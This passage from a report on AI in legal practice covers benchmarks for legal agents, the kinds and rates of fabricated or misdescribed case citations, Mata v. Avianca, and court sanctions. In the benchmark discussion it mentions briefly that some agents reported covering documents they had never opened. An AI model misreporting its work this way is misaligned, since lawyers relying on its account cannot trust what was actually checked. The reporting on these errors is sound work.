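Even the implausible case in which every rubric is either very short or very long does not quite reach 27%. This suggests that errors cluster, with many in some drafts and none in others. One reason is how Harvey writes its rubrics. Each issue in the acquisition memo has four to nine criteria, so an agent that overlooks one contract can fail several at once. But the private tasks may have shorter rubrics than the public ones, which would also raise the score.

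*Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) provides firmer evidence from an experiment that ran several models on all 1,251 tasks then in the public set. The best standard setup, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, satisfied 82.8% of the criteria and completed 11.8% of the tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have completed only about 2% of the tasks, even with just 20 criteria in every rubric. Rubric length cannot plausibly explain the gap between 2% and 11.8%.

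If the private tasks also average 60 criteria, a model that fails 3.7% of the criteria would make about 2.2 errors per draft. Since 27% of the drafts have no errors, the rest would average about three each. The reviewing lawyer does not know which drafts contain errors or where those errors are.

Geng and Liu also looked at what went wrong in 1,251 drafts by GPT-5.5. Nearly two-thirds of the failed criteria involved missing facts, wrong or missing numbers and dates, misused legal rules, the wrong form of document or incomplete coverage. Some agents reported covering documents they had never opened. A paralegal would catch many of these mistakes by comparing the draft with the file.

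Software can do some of this checking. Geng and Liu added written procedures and automatic checks of dates, figures and citations. With these additions, GPT-5.5 met 89.9% of the criteria, up from 79.8%, and completed 11.0% of the tasks, up from 3.8%. Sonnet 4.6 met 90.2% of the criteria, up from 82.8%, but its completed tasks barely changed, from 11.8% to 12.0%. A draft can improve and still be incomplete because some errors remain. Geng and Liu were testing their own system, which has 1,251 written procedures, the same as the number of tasks in the benchmark. They took steps to keep answers out of the procedures, but the gains may be smaller on new work.

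### Shorter checklists and a human comparison

Results are much more favourable on APEX-Agents, a test from the AI training company Mercor. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 corporate-law tasks set in twelve simulated projects, which contain about 161 files each on average. Early in 2026 the best model completed 25.9% of the law tasks. Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* later ranked GPT-6 Astra first, with 73.4%. GPT-6 Astra met 88.9% of the criteria on average. Gemini 4 Argon met a higher share of the criteria on Harvey's test but completed a far smaller share of the tasks.

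GPT-6 Astra appears on all three leaderboards, and its all-pass score falls as the rubrics get longer:

| Test | Average criteria per task | Tasks completed by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, corporate law | 4.57 | 73.4% |
| Legal Research Bench | 9.35 | 39.4% |
| Harvey's benchmark, Vals version | About 60 in the public set | 7.1% |

The tasks, tools and model settings also differ, so rubric length is only part of the explanation. But scores were also lower on questions with longer rubrics within Legal Research Bench, where every model had the same tools. Drozdov and colleagues report an average all-pass score of 41.8% on questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% on those with thirteen or more.

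A short rubric can also be too lenient. In one APEX-Agents task, the agent must write a memo on the maximum liability of two companies after a shipping accident. The rubric's three criteria are the correct figure for each company and the conclusion that the figures are equal. A memo could meet all three and still explain the law badly. Tyler Alexander of Thomson Reuters argues in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (2026) that a high score means little if the tasks do not reflect how legal work unfolds. The company had experienced attorneys review its CoCounsel product on 50 complex tasks, but a vendor's review of its own product is weak evidence of how it compares with others.

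A single run can also make an agent look more dependable than it is. Vidgen and colleagues had each model attempt every task eight times, including tasks in banking and consulting. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model at the time, completed 24.0% of all the tasks on an average attempt. It completed 36.7% at least once but 13.4% on all eight attempts. Newer models may be more consistent, but a firm that tries an agent once on a sample matter learns little about how it will do the next time.

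Unlike these three tests, a study that Vals AI published in October 2025 compared AI products with lawyers doing the same work. It put 200 US legal research questions to a group of lawyers and four AI products: Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for half the score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for the rest. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

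The AI products beat the lawyers on 150 of the questions by an average of 31 points, while the lawyers' average margin where they won was nine points. The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types, especially where questions required context, judgment or a comparison of several states' laws. That fits the later finding that agents struggle to reconcile conflicting authorities. LawSites reports that the lawyers averaged about 23 minutes per question, while the AI products took seconds or minutes.

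According to LawSites, the largest vendors, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, saying that the study was not designed for enterprise tools. The results are therefore weak evidence about the research products that most law firms use. Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025, so the results also probably understate what current models can do. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) objects that the lawyers appear to have had little incentive to keep working on each question and no supervising partner to send back weak answers. This criticism is fair if the lawyers' score is taken as a measure of a law firm's finished work, but it matters less if the question is whether AI can replace the person who writes the first draft.

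### Whether all-pass is a fair standard

Harvey and Vals AI both defend all-pass scoring as the standard lawyers apply in practice. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks in a deal is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price or surface after closing. Vals AI adds that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one because it may look sound. Court rules partly support all-pass scoring, since a defendant who leaves one allegation in a complaint unanswered may concede it.

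Drafts by people might fail too, and the October 2025 study offers some support for this. The lawyers had fewer answers that scored zero than the AI products did, but more that earned only partial credit. Vals AI attributes the partial scores to the lawyers' shorter, more direct answers, which could leave out elements of the model answer. An experienced lawyer may omit a point because the reader already knows it, and the omission would count as an error under a rubric.

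Small marking errors can also have a large effect on all-pass scores. If a judge wrongly rejected 1% of criteria at random, a perfect draft would pass a 60-criterion rubric only 55% of the time. Wrongly accepting criteria would raise the score. On Legal Research Bench, the AI judge agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87.4% of rubric items, while agreement among the attorneys averaged 83.4%. Faulty criteria are even more serious, because a single one can make a task impossible to pass. The 17 faulty criteria that Harvey removed could have ruled out a perfect score on as many as 17 of the 120 private tasks.

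Nobody has published a human all-pass score for any of these tests. The lawyers who wrote the model answers for Legal Research Bench knew what the rubrics required, so their work cannot serve as a baseline. Harvey's published results cover only AI agents. Vidgen and colleagues came closest. To check their instructions, rubrics and time estimates, they had experts who had not written the tasks complete 96 of them from scratch. They found minor problems in 10% of the tasks but did not report how many of the experts' answers passed.

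The claim that lawyers would also fail is therefore plausible but untested. Harvey's benchmark has no human score, so a 27% result does not show that agents do worse than associates or paralegals. If the criteria really are essential, though, a firm should not send out the agent's work without review. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) points out that Harvey, a vendor, and its research partners decided what counts as good legal work. A firm deciding whether an agent can take over a paralegal's first drafts would learn more from comparing how long a lawyer needs to correct the agent's drafts and the paralegal's. Geng and Liu estimate that their system produces a draft about 70 times as fast as a lawyer, but none of these tests measures how long a lawyer takes to find and fix the errors.

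## Invented and misdescribed legal citations

Language models both invent court decisions and cite real ones for things the court never said. Anyone who looks up an invented decision will discover the problem in minutes, but a lawyer may have to read thirty pages to find that a real one has been misdescribed. Connecting the models to a legal database has reduced inventions much more than misdescriptions.

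### Five kinds of citation error

An American case citation packs several facts into one line. In *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), the names identify the parties. The numbers point to volume 997 of a published series of decisions, where this one begins on page 762 and the passage that matters is on page 767. The brackets give the court and the year. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, studied filings that judges had criticised and sorted the errors into five kinds:

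| Error | Example | How a reader can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no decision | Search for the case |
| Mismatched name | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Look up the number and compare the names |
| Wrong page | A brief cites page 511 of a decision for a point that is on page 514 | Read the cited page |
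| Altered quotation | A plaintiff in Colorado put words in quotation marks that *Chambers v. NASCO* does not contain | Search the decision for the exact words |
| Misdescribed holding | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving defamation that the decision does not discuss | Read and understand the decision |

The researchers made the wrong-page example by altering a genuine brief. The other examples come from 2025 filings. A holding is the legal conclusion that decides a case, as opposed to the background or the parties' arguments, so describing it correctly takes some legal knowledge.

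Altered quotations range from trivial to serious. One of the Princeton test examples changes "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions", which means the same thing. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces a more serious one from a real filing, which attributes the sentence "The duty to supervise is nondelegable" to *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a well-known decision on electronic evidence. The sentence does not appear in the decision. But the case is real, the citation is accurate and the sentence fits the principles the *Zubulake* litigation is known for, so a lawyer who knows the case well might be the least likely to check.

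People also get citations wrong. Liu and colleagues ran checking software on briefs from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and found more than ten mistakes, such as *Gieg v. DRR* for *Gieg v. DDR* and volume 216 for volume 276. They also found a court document from 2009 that discusses a made-up citation. But a reader can usually work out which case a mistyped citation refers to, while an invented citation does not refer to a real case.

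### How a language model produces them

Legal citations follow a fixed format, so a language model can imitate one without looking up a case. It learns the facts of a particular decision only if they appear often enough in its training text, as they do for famous cases. For an obscure case, the model can still fill in the citation with plausible names and numbers, and may cite a decision that does not exist.

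*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models without access to a database. Even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100 at supplying or completing citations. On the tasks that depended most on recall, 20 of the 21 gave a specific but wrong or barely relevant authority more than 94% of the time, which is far less useful to a paralegal than an answer of "I don't know."

Mismatched names have a similar cause. A database company assigned the number 2019 WL 1396975, and nothing in it suggests the names Dolberry and Jakob. To cite the case correctly, the model must have memorised the pair, and a small error in recall attaches one case's name to another case's number.

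Page numbers are just as arbitrary, and the model may be unable to look them up. Free copies of decisions often lack the page breaks of the official volumes, so an agent can read the right decision and still have to guess the page. When Liu and colleagues had agents retrieve decisions, about a fifth of the results had no usable text or no page numbers.

A model can alter quotations because it predicts the words inside quotation marks the same way it predicts any others. It may have learned the gist of a passage and several paraphrases of it, so the most probable wording is not always the judge's. Software can copy the passage directly from the source or check the quotation against it, but only if someone builds in that step.

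A model can misdescribe a holding when it summarises a passage that is not the court's own view, such as the losing side's argument or an older rule that the judge is about to reject. These errors are harder to prevent than invented citations because such passages often use the same vocabulary as the holding.

### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

With retrieval, the model can copy a citation, such as the name and number of *Dolberry v. Jakob*, from search results instead of generating it from training. Ordinary software can then confirm that every case in the answer is in the database. This should stop most invented cases and mismatched names, but it does not ensure that the search found the right decision or that the model described it correctly.

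*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of errors from commercial research tools that already used retrieval. When asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case by a different judge. In another answer, it presented the rule in *Arturo D.* as good law and cited in support the decision that had overruled it. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool stated the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. It also wrongly reported that a court had recognised players' rights to the digital goods they made in the game Second Life. The court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, which owned the game.

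Magesh and colleagues compared each tool's answers with the documents it had retrieved. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations and poor retrieval to 20%. For Lexis+ AI, the figures were 28% and 47%. A hallucination could have more than one cause. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than the Westlaw tool, which often retrieved suitable documents but misinterpreted them. Almost none of the hallucinations came from a tool agreeing with a mistaken user, a common worry about chatbots.

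Newer models still often fail to distinguish a passage that supports a claim from one that merely concerns the same subject. Verma gave fourteen model configurations a paragraph from a legal document, along with text presented as its cited source, and asked whether the citation supported the claim. The models detected the mismatch at least 93% of the time when the text came from an unrelated case, but in court opinions they did so only 37% to 61% of the time when it came from a different page of the right case. GPT-5.4 missed 40% of these wrong-page mismatches even with extended reasoning.

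Some of those misses may not be real errors, because a neighbouring page can support the same point. But legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's answer key 84% to 88% of the time, so disagreement over the key is too small to explain the whole gap. A model that accepts a merely related page when checking a brief will probably also cite one when drafting.

### The Stanford and Yale study of commercial tools

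The examples from Lexis+ AI and Westlaw come from the best-known study of hallucinations in legal research products, which is now mostly of historical interest. LexisNexis was advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Magesh and colleagues, six researchers mainly at Stanford and Yale, wanted to test such claims. They preregistered the study on 22 March 2024, filing their questions before running them, so they could not later select the ones the tools got wrong.

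The 202 questions came in four groups:

- 80 general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation;
- 70 about law that differed between courts or had changed over time;
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels;
- 30 about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

One false statement, or one source that did not support its claim, made the whole answer a hallucination, even if every case in it was real. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The researchers ran the questions in March and April 2024, and in late May for the Westlaw tool:

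| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 |

*What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (LLRX, 2026) reports that GPT-4, working without a database, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. Retrieval clearly helped, but Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate understates how unreliable it was. It failed to give a complete answer to most questions, and about half of its remaining answers contained a hallucination. The Westlaw tool's rate is partly due to its longer answers, which averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and so had more room for false statements.

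The first version of the study tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI but not its Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI draws on practice guides and was not meant for researching statutes and court decisions, as Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reports. The researchers replied that the company had refused their repeated requests for the Westlaw tool, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). They then got access and found that the Westlaw tool, which the company considered the right one for this research, had a hallucination rate of 33%, worse than that of Lexis+ AI.

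Both vendors also disputed the rates. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, wrote for Thomson Reuters that internal tests had found about 90% accuracy on the questions customers ask, and that the study included types of question the company rarely or never saw. LexisNexis said its own research had found a lower error rate and that the study's researchers had not contacted it beforehand, as Lerner reported for Law360 Pulse.

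Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were deliberately hard, and they do not estimate the error rate in everyday use because only the vendors know what lawyers typically ask. They were testing the advertised claim that retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, and they found that it had not. The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises and still hallucinated often on general research, so odd questions do not explain the result. The vendors' objection is a good reason not to quote 17% or 33% as the error rate in a law office. But an accuracy of 90% would still leave one answer in ten wrong, and the vendors have not published the tests behind their figures.

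Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, later argued for the word "errors" because people often take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026), a paper about measuring false legal citations, misdescribes the study through this confusion. It says the study found fabricated citations in 17% to 33% of responses, but the study counted every kind of false statement.

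### Measurements since 2024

LexisNexis has since released Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel in August 2025, as LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out. A Princeton thesis, *Fact or Fiction?*, found that the Westlaw tool had improved but that hallucinations still recurred. No comparable independent test of the newer products seems to have replaced the 2024 figures, and *Commit or Abstain?*, a paper from October 2026, still cites those figures as evidence about commercial tools.

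One case involving the newer software is *United States v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court in April 2026 criticised a brief that a lawyer's office had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief cannot show how often this happens, but it fits what one would expect from software that uses retrieval, which is that it would cite genuine cases but describe them unreliably.

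*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) is the most recent test of models with search. It gave 33 models 500 questions based on Thai court decisions, which they answered first from memory and then with a tool for searching the statutes. Search raised the scores of 27 models and lowered those of six. The best model scored only 7.78 out of 10 with search, but the score measures the verdict and the reasoning, not how often models invent citations.

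The Thai project also shows that a genuine citation can mislead when the law has changed. In 2014 Thailand's Supreme Court refused a woman's claim to her dead sister's pension payment because the statute did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that reads today's text will cite the right section but give the wrong answer for that case. In a separate experiment, 13 models with public weights scored 0.25 points lower out of 10 when they read the current text of an amended section instead of the original. They scored 0.45 points lower where the amendment had changed the rule itself.

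Measured fabrication rates also depend on how complete the checking database is. Ovcharov collected 400 answers to questions about Ukrainian law from four commercial models and checked the citations against an index of statutes that courts had cited. With a small index, 15% to 21% of the citations appeared to be fabricated. With a much larger index, the rate for the same answers fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%. All 54 provisions that the small index had failed to recognise were real.

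### Fabrication rates in eight ChatGPT models

Liu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by checking citations in both CourtListener and Westlaw. They gave 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The researchers based the prompts on real filings with invented citations, writing requests that could have produced those filings. One prompt was for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation against waiving a plaintiff's court fees, and included the instruction to "cite relevant cases".

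The models produced more than 8,000 citations. The researchers counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or if its name and number belonged to different cases. The fabrication rate was about 25% for the GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, from August 2024, but it rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. That rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The overall rate of citation errors is at least this high, because the researchers did not count wrong pages, altered quotations or misdescribed holdings.

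Nobody has established why GPT-5.1 did worse. A shift in newer models toward obscure cases, which are harder to recall, does not seem to explain it. The GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases, with a median as low as 105 later citations per case, yet had the lowest fabrication rates. GPT-3.5 cited mostly landmark cases, with a median of over 500.

This experiment is too limited to support the claim in *Commit or Abstain?* that the problem is not fading with newer models. The eight models were free defaults, not the strongest available, and the newest is now more than a year old. Liu and colleagues do not describe giving them a search tool for this experiment. The results are good evidence of what a self-represented litigant might have got from free ChatGPT in late 2025, but weak evidence about a law firm that uses a late-2026 model with a legal database, because such a model can look up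 a case instead of relying on its training.

The Princeton rates also cannot be compared directly with the 17% to 33% from the commercial tools. Magesh and colleagues counted answers with at least one false statement of any kind, while Liu and colleagues counted individual citations. Because a document can contain many citations, a small error rate per citation can still mean that a large share of documents contain an error.

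### What the rates mean for a brief with 20 citations

Suppose the bakery's lawyer asks a model for a brief with 20 citations and does not check them. If each citation has the same chance *p* of being fabricated, and the errors are independent, the chance that the brief contains at least one fabrication is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^20

| Model | Fabricated citations | Average number per brief | Chance of at least one |
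|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% | 5 | 99.7% |
| Best GPT-4o release | 1.23% | 0.25 | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 1.3 | 74% |

Even the best of these models would include an invented case, or a real name on the wrong case, in more than one brief in five. The chance rises with the number of citations, reaching 39% for the GPT-4o release and 93% for GPT-5.1 in a brief with 40. Newer models tend to cite more cases per document, so the number of fabrications can grow even if the rate per citation does not.

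The errors are probably not independent. A model may do well on a familiar subject and invent several cases on an obscure one, and errors seem to cluster similarly in some drafts on Harvey's benchmark. If GPT-5.1's fabrications always came in groups of five, the average would still be 1.3 per brief, but only about 26% of briefs would contain any. Clustering matters less for the GPT-4o release at the top of the range, because with an average of 0.25 fabrications per brief, no more than about 25% of briefs could contain any.

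By the same formula, developers would need a fabrication rate of about 0.05%, or one citation in 2,000, for 99% of 20-citation briefs to contain no fabrications. Search should bring models closer to that rate for invented cases. Nobody has published a comparable per-citation rate for misdescribed holdings in current research products, and a lawyer who confirms that all 20 cases exist has not yet checked whether the brief describes their holdings correctly.

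## Checking citations before and after they reach a court

A false citation can get past five people before it affects a judgment: the drafter, the lawyer who signs the filing, the opposing lawyer, the judge's law clerk and the judge. The drafter can usually catch an invented case in minutes. By the time a judge discovers that the case is invented, several people may have spent hours looking for it, and the court has to deal with the lawyer's conduct as well as the lawsuit.

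### The invented case in *Mata v. Avianca*

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, records that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from a federal appeals court.

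Steven Schwartz, who drafted the filing, could have searched for *Varghese* in a free database. Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed it, did not read any of the cases. Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the court. Judge Kevin Castel ordered the claimant's lawyers to produce copies, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had also written, which contained more false citations.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and attached *Varghese* to his opinion as an example. As a result, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main commercial databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first loaded the full text of the fake decision, with links to the other fake decisions it cited. Within days they had replaced the text with an image that had no links and couldn't be searched.

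### What each check costs

If the bakery's paralegal needs two minutes to confirm that a case exists and ten more to read the cited pages, checking a brief with 20 citations would take four hours. The paralegal would spend 40 minutes of that looking for invented cases and the rest checking whether the real ones say what the brief claims.

Confirming that a case exists is much quicker than establishing that it doesn't. Liu and colleagues collected 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs written before ChatGPT, and the free database CourtListener lacked 2,854 of them, or about 10%, so anyone who relies on that database alone will suspect many genuine cases. Checking further may require a commercial service, which can charge up to $100 per query. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, so a tribunal there could reasonably say that checking a case takes "a simple search".

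The signing lawyer can make a second check faster by asking the paralegal to attach each decision with the cited passage marked. The opposing lawyer has to find the decisions without that help, and their client pays for the search. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the plaintiff's lawyer caught six invented cases in the opening brief. The other side called them citation or formatting errors and kept citing fake cases. The appeal papers eventually contained 23 false citations.

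Courts sometimes make the offending lawyer pay for this work. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports on a lawyer whom a federal judge removed from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. But in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), as Verma recounts, a California appeal court refused to award sanctions to opposing counsel because they had not alerted it to the false citations. This gives lawyers a reason to check the cases their opponents cite, although the law on whether they must is still developing.

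If the opposing lawyer misses a false citation, the law clerk and the judge have to find it among everything else they read. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes a New York magistrate judge, Lee Dunst, who had to research lawyers' misuse of AI instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure". Nobody seems to have measured how many hours courts spend on this. If the judge also misses the citation, it can end up in a court order.

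### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in April 2025. It had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The most recent published breakdown comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, which downloaded the database on 12 October. Of the 2,184 cases at that time, 1,492 (68%) were from the United States. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the US cases (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). About 20 involved others, such as expert witnesses.

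The US cases involving lawyers grew quickly:

| Year of decision | US cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

One further case has no date. Growth in the whole database looks similar. Robert's quarterly counts for 2026 are 462, 435, 376 and, as of 23 November, 117. If these counts cover every country, the database has 1,390 cases from 2026 so far, compared with 944 from all earlier years.

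The problem may also have peaked, since the quarterly counts have recently fallen. Liu and colleagues describe court filings with false citations as growing steadily, but they plot a cumulative total, which cannot fall. Some of the decline is probably due to recording delays. The database gained 150 cases between 12 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be older decisions. Later additions will raise the recent counts, but they would have to be much larger than this to remove the decline.

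Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Alternatively, the errors may have become harder to see. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the problem now often appears as false quotations. If so, fewer decisions about invented cases would be weak evidence that filings misdescribe real cases less often.

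The database includes decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that the party had used AI, which he calls a judgment call. Many entries record only a warning rather than a punishment.

These counts cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides about 40 million US cases filed since January 2023 by the 955 then in the database and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. But the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, and presumably many in which nobody filed a brief. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that the true number of errors is almost certainly higher.

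The database also cannot show how many false citations go undetected. A false citation is included only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. His checking software shows that courts miss some. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas federal court warned a self-represented litigant without establishing whether the brief contained any hallucinations. Charlotin reports that the software found at least two, along with several misdescribed sources.

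### Rule 11 and the range of sanctions

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 is the main basis for sanctions in civil cases in the federal trial courts. Under the rule, the person who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its arguments have legal support. An invented case cannot provide that support, and a real case that the filing describes wrongly may not provide it either.

An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion on the other side and wait 21 days, during which the signer can withdraw or correct the filing without penalty. A judge can also order the signer to explain the problem, and then the 21-day protection does not apply. Partly for that reason, the New York court in *Mata* required proof of bad faith, which Judge Castel found in the lawyers' "acts of conscious avoidance" and false statements after the court questioned the cases.

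The rule limits any sanction to what is enough to deter the signer and others from doing the same thing. It allows fines, orders to pay the other side's legal costs and non-financial measures, and a firm is normally responsible along with its lawyer. Appeals courts and professional disciplinary bodies have separate powers. Vaquill compares several of the best-known decisions:

| Decision | Sanction | Conduct that counted against the lawyer |
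|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York federal court, June 2023 | $5,000, and letters to the client and to judges falsely named as authors | Defended the invented cases and filed fake copies |
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado disciplinary judge, November 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, of which 90 days took effect | Hid the problem from the court and blamed an intern |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon federal court, December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204.38 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they had supported |
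| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | $2,500 | Was not forthcoming when the court asked |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | $2,500 for each lawyer and a six-month suspension from that court | Did not disclose the use of AI when correcting the filing |

In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. In the decisions in the table, the courts took the lawyer's response after the error was found almost as seriously as the error itself. This matters to paralegals and interns because a lawyer may be tempted to blame them. Crabill tried to do so, which made the outcome worse.

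In *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision on a brief prepared with CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit said that the risk of errors remains even when a trusted legal technology provider stands behind a tool. Lawyers who buy professional software therefore still have to check its output, although the choice of source can affect the penalty. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a California federal court refused sanctions over an invented case because the lawyer had relied on Bloomberg Law and had been neither reckless nor dishonest.

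Many penalties are much smaller than the one in *Couvrette*. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course for a lawyer whose motion the judge still partly granted. Konnath's *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance* (2026) reports that an Indiana federal judge cut a recommended $7,500 penalty to $2,000 in May 2026, citing recent guidance from the Seventh Circuit. Vaquill reports a median of $3,000 among the 158 US lawyer cases with a recorded sum above $1. The other 429 cases, almost three-quarters of the total, have no such sum on record.

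### Florida's rule on verifying authorities

In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended court rules (No. SC2026-0673) to require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. The library links the change to the burden that false citations place on court staff.

Rule 11 already covers invented cases, and Florida's wording differs mainly in being more specific. A lawyer accused under Rule 11 can argue that the inquiry was reasonable, perhaps because the research tool had a good reputation. In Florida, a verification that every authority exists is false if one of them doesn't, however reasonable the inquiry was. The explicit statement may also prompt people who did not know that AI invents cases to check before they file.

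The rule's reach beyond invented cases is less clear. "Accurately cited" plainly rules out a wrong name or page number, but a lawyer could argue that a citation is accurate even if the brief misdescribes the decision's holding. Florida courts may have to settle that.

Some jurisdictions require parties to disclose their use of AI, as Liu and colleagues note. In a standing order, the Southern District of Texas cautions lawyers and self-represented litigants against using AI without checking its output, according to Bloomberg Government. The Fifth Circuit considered but did not adopt a certification rule for AI, while the Ninth Circuit in *Lnu* imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm. Clio argues that lawyers probably just need to follow the existing rules. Those rules do already require lawyers to check their citations, and a lawyer who signs a filing without reading the cases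 can sign a new certification just as carelessly.

### Whether sanctions deter

The evidence that sanctions deter false citations is weak. US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, well after the publicity around *Mata*. AI use was also growing, so the number might have risen faster without sanctions. The decline in 2026 came after both heavier penalties and better software, and the database cannot separate their effects.

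The fines alone give lawyers little reason to check citations. If checking a brief takes four hours of a paralegal's time and costs $400, it saves money only when the chance of a $3,000 fine is above about 13%. The chance is probably much lower, since most briefs contain no invented cases and courts miss some of those that do. Lawyers probably worry more about public embarrassment and suspension than about the money.

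Deterrence also depends on lawyers knowing that AI tools can be wrong. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn studied 114 US cases up to October 2025 and found that in many of them the lawyer had not understood this. About 90% of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small firms make up most of the profession, so this figure does not prove that they are more careless, but they have fewer people to do a second check.

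Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, one of them in four cases within 30 days. Some of those filings may have been in progress before the first reprimand, but they still show that being caught does not always stop the problem quickly. A recent case suggests that some lawyers respond by hiding the error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. The court's opinion on sanctions is dated 13 November 2026.

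Sanctions have even less effect on self-represented litigants, because courts rarely impose them. Of 25 US entries from mid-January 2026 in Charlotin's database, 16 record a warning and one a $500 fine. These litigants can still lose a case over a false citation. The Indiana Lawyer's *AI use by pro se litigants presents challenges for courts* describes two homeowners who cited 14 fabricated cases in an appeal against a contractor. The court imposed no sanctions but held that they had forfeited every issue they raised, and they lost. It said that people without lawyers must meet the same standard, but accepted that they often lack the databases needed to check a citation.

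### How well software finds false citations

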